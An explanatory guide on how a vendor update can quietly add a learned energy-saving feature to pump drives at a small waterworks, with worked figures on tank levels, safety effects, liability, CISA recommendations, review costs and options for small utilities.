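Operators can acquire machine learning through an update to equipment they already own. Suppose an electronic drive sets the speed of each pump at a waterworks. The drive's manufacturer releases a security update that also adds an energy-saving feature, which is on by default. The feature learns the site's routine and slows the pumps when it predicts that full flow isn't needed. A technician installs the update as routine maintenance.

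One evening the feature misjudges a peak and cuts each pump from 600 to 480 m³/h. Together the pumps now supply only 60 m³/h more than peak consumption, so refilling the tank from 2.5 to 4.5 m would take 16 hours 40 minutes instead of 3 hours 20 minutes. With one pump out, the level falls by 84 cm an hour instead of 60. The emergency switch at 1.0 m doesn't help much, because it starts the pumps through the same drives. The feature therefore weakens both normal control and the safety function. It also bypasses the PLC's limits on learned controllers, because nobody had classed the drives as learned controllers.

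The manufacturer has technical control of the feature, but the waterworks is still responsible for the town's water supply. Liability may depend on whether the release notes mentioned the feature and whether anyone at the waterworks should have read them. A feature intended only to save energy isn't a safety component under the EU definition.

Refusing the update would leave a known security hole open. The operator should instead try it on a spare drive first, and treat any change in what a device can do as a change to the plant, even if the supplier calls it maintenance. CISA advises operators to use contracts that require suppliers to describe AI features explicitly and to let the operator control when those features are on. It also recommends asking for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. The operator could learn from this list that the drive now contains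 a model, but not necessarily that the model can slow a pump during an emergency.

If the feature is installed anyway, the hourly balance check for drift would detect it, because with both pumps running the level would end the hour 48 cm lower than expected. If staff can't turn the feature off, they should reinstall the old version and isolate the drives from the network until the manufacturer provides a fix that doesn't include the feature.

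### Can a small utility do all this?

CISA advises involving senior leadership, OT, IT and AI specialists, and a cybersecurity team in governance. At a town waterworks, one engineer may do most of these jobs, but CISA offers no shorter list for utilities that small.

The costs are an obstacle. Suppose the waterworks reviews four model versions a year, and each takes an engineer three days at €700 a day. The reviews would cost €8,400 before the supplier's fee, and the savings are at most €12,000. A company with 50 similar tanks could spread the same reviews over all of them, at €168 a tank, although it would still have to check each site's limits.

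A small utility may not need machine learning. In the earlier example, changing the PLC's start and stop levels alone saved €21 of the possible €33. A timer could make that change before 22:00 every evening. Staff would have to switch it off during hot weather or a pump outage because it wouldn't adapt, but the engineer can read the whole program in a minute.

A utility that still wants a model can limit it to forecasts, which need far less testing. Utilities can also share an engineer, negotiate a joint contract and use the same spare PLC for testing. Shared tests don't cover everything, because valves in one town may take longer to open than those in another.

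Lighter legal duties are a weaker response, partly because a town's customers need clean water as much as a city's do. The 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized providers use a simplified quality management system, but this helps small suppliers more than small waterworks.

Regulators can help by collecting reports from many sites. If 500 similar waterworks ran learned controllers for a year and reported every accident, a clean record would rule out accident rates above 0.006 per site per year. A clean year at a single waterworks would rule out only rates above 3. A regulator could also publish a standard contract and a common set of test evenings. Sheh and Stanley want NIST's profile to offer practical steps for people at any level of AI expertise. That would help, but a small utility can't use the profile yet.

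Even with all this help, somebody on site has to know how to withdraw the controller and run the old rule. A utility that can't have such a person on every shift should use machine learning only for forecasts, or for setpoints within a range that would be safe if nobody intervened.
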